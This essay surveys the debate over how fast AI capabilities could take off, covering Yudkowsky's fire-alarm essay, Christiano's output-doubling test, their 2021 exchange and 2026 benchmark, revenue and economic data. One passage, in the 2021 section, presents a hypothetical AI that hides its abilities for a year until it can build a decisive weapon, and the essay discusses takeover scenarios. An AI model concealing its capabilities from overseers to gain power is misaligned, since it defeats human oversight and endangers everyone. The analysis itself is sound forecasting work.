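In 2017 Yudkowsky went further than he had in 2008 and argued that even good evidence would not produce agreement in time. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced his essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can.

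The essay begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke in. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky attributed this to people looking to others before deciding whether to seem worried. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

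He did not think anything comparable would happen before AGI, because people could dispute every sign. He gave examples of inventors who had misjudged their own prospects. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Most people know less than the leading project, so a development can look equally distant to them whether it is decades or months away.

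At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, who had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered, tentatively. One named a test of common-sense language understanding on which programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent, and said they would not reach 80 to 90. A few months later a new result reached about 70. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers' confidence about decades did not come from any model of progress they could use to forecast two years ahead.

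The essay has held up well on one point. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics just before AGI saying that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation, though he called this example implausibly specific. AI systems now do both, at least passably, and researchers still disagree about how close AGI is. The essay has held up less well in giving considerable weight to a scenario in which outsiders would see little before the end, as with the secret project that built the atomic bomb, because the public has watched AI improve for years.

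### Christiano's output test

The debate lacked a numerical threshold for takeoff speed, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed one in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years. A four-year doubling requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling 100 per cent.

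Christiano expected a slow takeoff because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a powerful thing a little earlier. Before there is AI that can transform the world in a year, there should be AI that can do it in four. *Slow* describes only the last stage, since he expected AI to affect the economy more, and sooner, than it would if nothing happened until a sudden jump. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and moderate if it took months or years. Most of the takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would be moderate by that standard. AI Impacts also checked his four-to-one rule against estimates of past output. The exceptions it found were thousands of years ago, including one between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when farming was spreading.

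Smooth progress can still fail the test. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the simplest case. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so world output is the sum of what people and AI produce. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. The table extends that calculation to faster growth and assumes that human output rises by 3 per cent a year.

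| AI output grows each year | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of world output in the four years before | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | About equal to human output | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | About half of human output | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | About an eighth of human output | 1.3-fold | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential in every row, so the test measures how steep the curve is and cannot detect a jump. The test also depends on how well AI replaces people. If AI needs human help with part of every job, it will affect output less and later.

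Tom Davidson has modelled such a course in more detail. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden step but is still too steep to ski down.

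### The 2021 argument over warnings

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the post in an online chat that September. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that growth would climb from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent. He thought it most likely that output would grow at about 5 per cent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He expected world output to keep returning to its trend, whatever happened, until an AI was powerful enough to push it off that trend permanently.

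He gave several reasons why weaker AI would have little effect on economic output. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, he said, but companies need years to get permission to sell it, and the same delays would hold back driverless cars and houses built by AI. A technology that is 95 per cent complete may also have far less than 95 per cent of its full effect. No currency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year before Bitcoin. An AI might also hide its abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog summary of the dispute, illustrates this with an AI whose IQ doubles every six months. If its IQ is 200 and it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon, it has a reason to hide its abilities for a year.

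The same summary shows how progress at a constant rate could feel sudden. In its example, an AI's IQ triples every year. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some test, and in the year it rises from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had left out the stage in between. He argued that AI will at some point make people and AI together twice as good at AI research. The next doubling of speed might take another six months and the one after that three. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it improves about as fast as they do, doubling in around a year, and saw no reason for this to happen only once AI doubles in ten seconds. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is close to the first doubling he described. But Christiano meant the whole field, and METR examined one company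 on well-specified tasks. If his illustrative schedule applied to Anthropic, its pace would double again by about the spring of 2027.

He did think a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI in research for reasons unrelated to its abilities and then suddenly changed their minds. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about a third.

Much of the disagreement was about chimpanzees. About seven million years separate them from us, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calculates that, on the same scale, AI would go from chimpanzee to human level in about a year, too quickly for a four-year doubling in between. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. He expected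 AI companies to find such changes early and introduce them gradually, because they are always trying to make their products more useful. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not been selecting for those abilities in humans either, and that brains shaped by making hand axes could nevertheless build nuclear plants. He concluded that some small changes to a design unlock many abilities at once, whether evolution or a company is doing the searching.

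### Looking for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed credit when events surprised other people but would not say in advance what he expected. They tried to find a bet on Codex, the programming model that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano guessed that its revenue would soon reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He offered to bet against Christiano's forecast, but they did not settle on terms.

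Christiano and Yudkowsky came closer to naming a sign when they discussed investment. Christiano expected research spending on AI to reach trillions of dollars, with revenue on a similar scale, before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, because he expected regulation to keep AI from earning so much. The next day he was less firm. He could imagine AGI coming from a line of work that had already made many companies rich, but he thought inventions more often came from an odd prototype developed elsewhere.

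They also discussed a year of 10 per cent growth in world output. Christiano thought such a year was very likely before any catastrophe. It was compatible with Yudkowsky's model, but he said that growth clearly due to widespread AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. Christiano pointed out that betting on any of this was difficult because Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended. *MIRI Conversations*, a later post that summarises the part of the series on technology forecasting and gradual progress, reports that the participants tended to talk past each other and struggled to find predictions that would test their views.

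Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had more success in the same series. He asked Yudkowsky for the least impressive technology that he strongly expected not to see before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky named an AI that could design a tiny machine or organism able to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. He said he would not be surprised by AI companions that hold convincing conversations online, since a company can release those without a regulator's approval. But he expected AGI to kill everyone before driverless cars went on sale. Such companions now exist. His prediction about driverless cars was partly wrong, because companies now sell rides in them in several American cities, though few people can buy one.

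### Later restatements

Neither man has changed his basic position. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, but he could not accept that one project with a tiny share of the world's resources would go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to taking over the world. He treated intelligence as an average over many abilities, so no single improvement would raise them all at once. His later posts on the size of discoveries and on chatbots developed the same argument.

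Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that this outcome is easier to predict than when or how it would happen. They compare the problem to running a nuclear reactor, where a self-amplifying process can outpace its operators. Their argument depends less on a rapid takeoff than Yudkowsky's did in 2008, because it would also apply to an AI that became dangerous over several years, and this makes it harder to test with growth curves.

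### Capability curves

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures length by how long the tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. In its January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, or roughly 3.6-fold growth a year, and about every 89 days since 2024, or roughly 17-fold. Growth became much faster, but no single model rose far above the trend.

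The recent rate is uncertain. In March METR corrected its method, which cut the latest values by up to 20 per cent. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires an 80 per cent success rate. In May METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, but it considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks. The measure has therefore become least informative now, when a change of speed would matter most.

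Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen more evenly. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The score rose about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch AI found that the best score had been growing about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, and the newer trend has been close to a straight line.

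Scores on single tests can change much more abruptly than an index that combines them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best AI score of about 0.5 per cent when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent in September with the standard software around the model. Christiano had predicted that AI would pass slowly through the human range on many tasks. This rise took only six months, but a sudden jump would not have produced the intermediate score in July.

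Both sides expected a smooth curve up to now. Hanson and Christiano expected it because they think progress consists of many small steps. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that progress over a short enough period might look exponential even inside a self-improving mind (p. 284), and in 2021 he expected output to stay on its trend until the end. If, for example, Hanson's view makes the smooth record of the past few years 90 per cent likely and Yudkowsky's makes it 70 per cent likely, someone who began with even odds should raise the probability of Hanson's view only to 56 per cent.

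The curve will become better evidence once AI does most of the research. Yudkowsky expected a break at about that point, so several years of steady progress after laboratories no longer needed human researchers would be strong evidence against his view. Until then, the increase in slope is more informative than the smoothness, and it slightly favours those who expected AI research to speed itself up. It does not favour Yudkowsky over Christiano, since both expected that.

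### Revenue, jobs and output

AI revenue has grown far faster than Christiano guessed for Codex. His guess, starting at $10 million in 2021, reaches about $320 million in 2026. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a rate near $70 billion. A Reuters source put Anthropic's rate at more than $65 billion at the end of July, and much of Anthropic's business comes from programming. Yudkowsky would have won the bet they never made. But OpenAI's revenue has more than tripled each year without an obvious jump, and Christiano expected smooth exponential growth in general.

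Revenue that triples every year also grows at about the pace that separates slow from fast in the table above. The comparison is loose because what customers pay for AI can be much less than what it adds to output, or much more if AI only replaces other products. The two companies together earn about 0.1 per cent of world output. If their revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the rest of the economy in about six years, but few industries grow that fast for that long.

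Recent investment counts against what Yudkowsky expected in 2021. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent over $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and *Tom's Hardware* reported that they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more. The same growth rate would take them past $1.2 trillion in 2027. Some of this money is for ordinary cloud computing and most of it isn't for research, so it does not quite meet the condition that he called prohibited. Still, AI companies are raising and earning sums that he doubted regulation would allow, and their revenue comes from the same general models that laboratories use in their own research.

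The effects on the wider economy are much smaller. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

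A study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, may explain part of the difference. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Gains shrink at every step between writing code and having something people use. Yudkowsky expected such losses between technology and output, but he blamed regulation, which does little to stop anyone from releasing an app.

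The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread loss of jobs in their August 2026 update. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is a real change in one group, but far from Davidson's threshold of AI that can do a fifth of all jobs.

World output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year. This does not yet favour Yudkowsky or Hanson, since Yudkowsky predicted that output would stay on trend and Hanson's view also allows for ordinary growth until the next jump. It is more of a problem for Christiano's forecast, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. If the first one-year doubling came in 2032, the four-year doubling would have to begin by 2028, and growth would have to average 19 per cent over those four years. The sooner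 someone expects superhuman AI to transform the economy, the sooner growth must rise for the takeoff to be slow.
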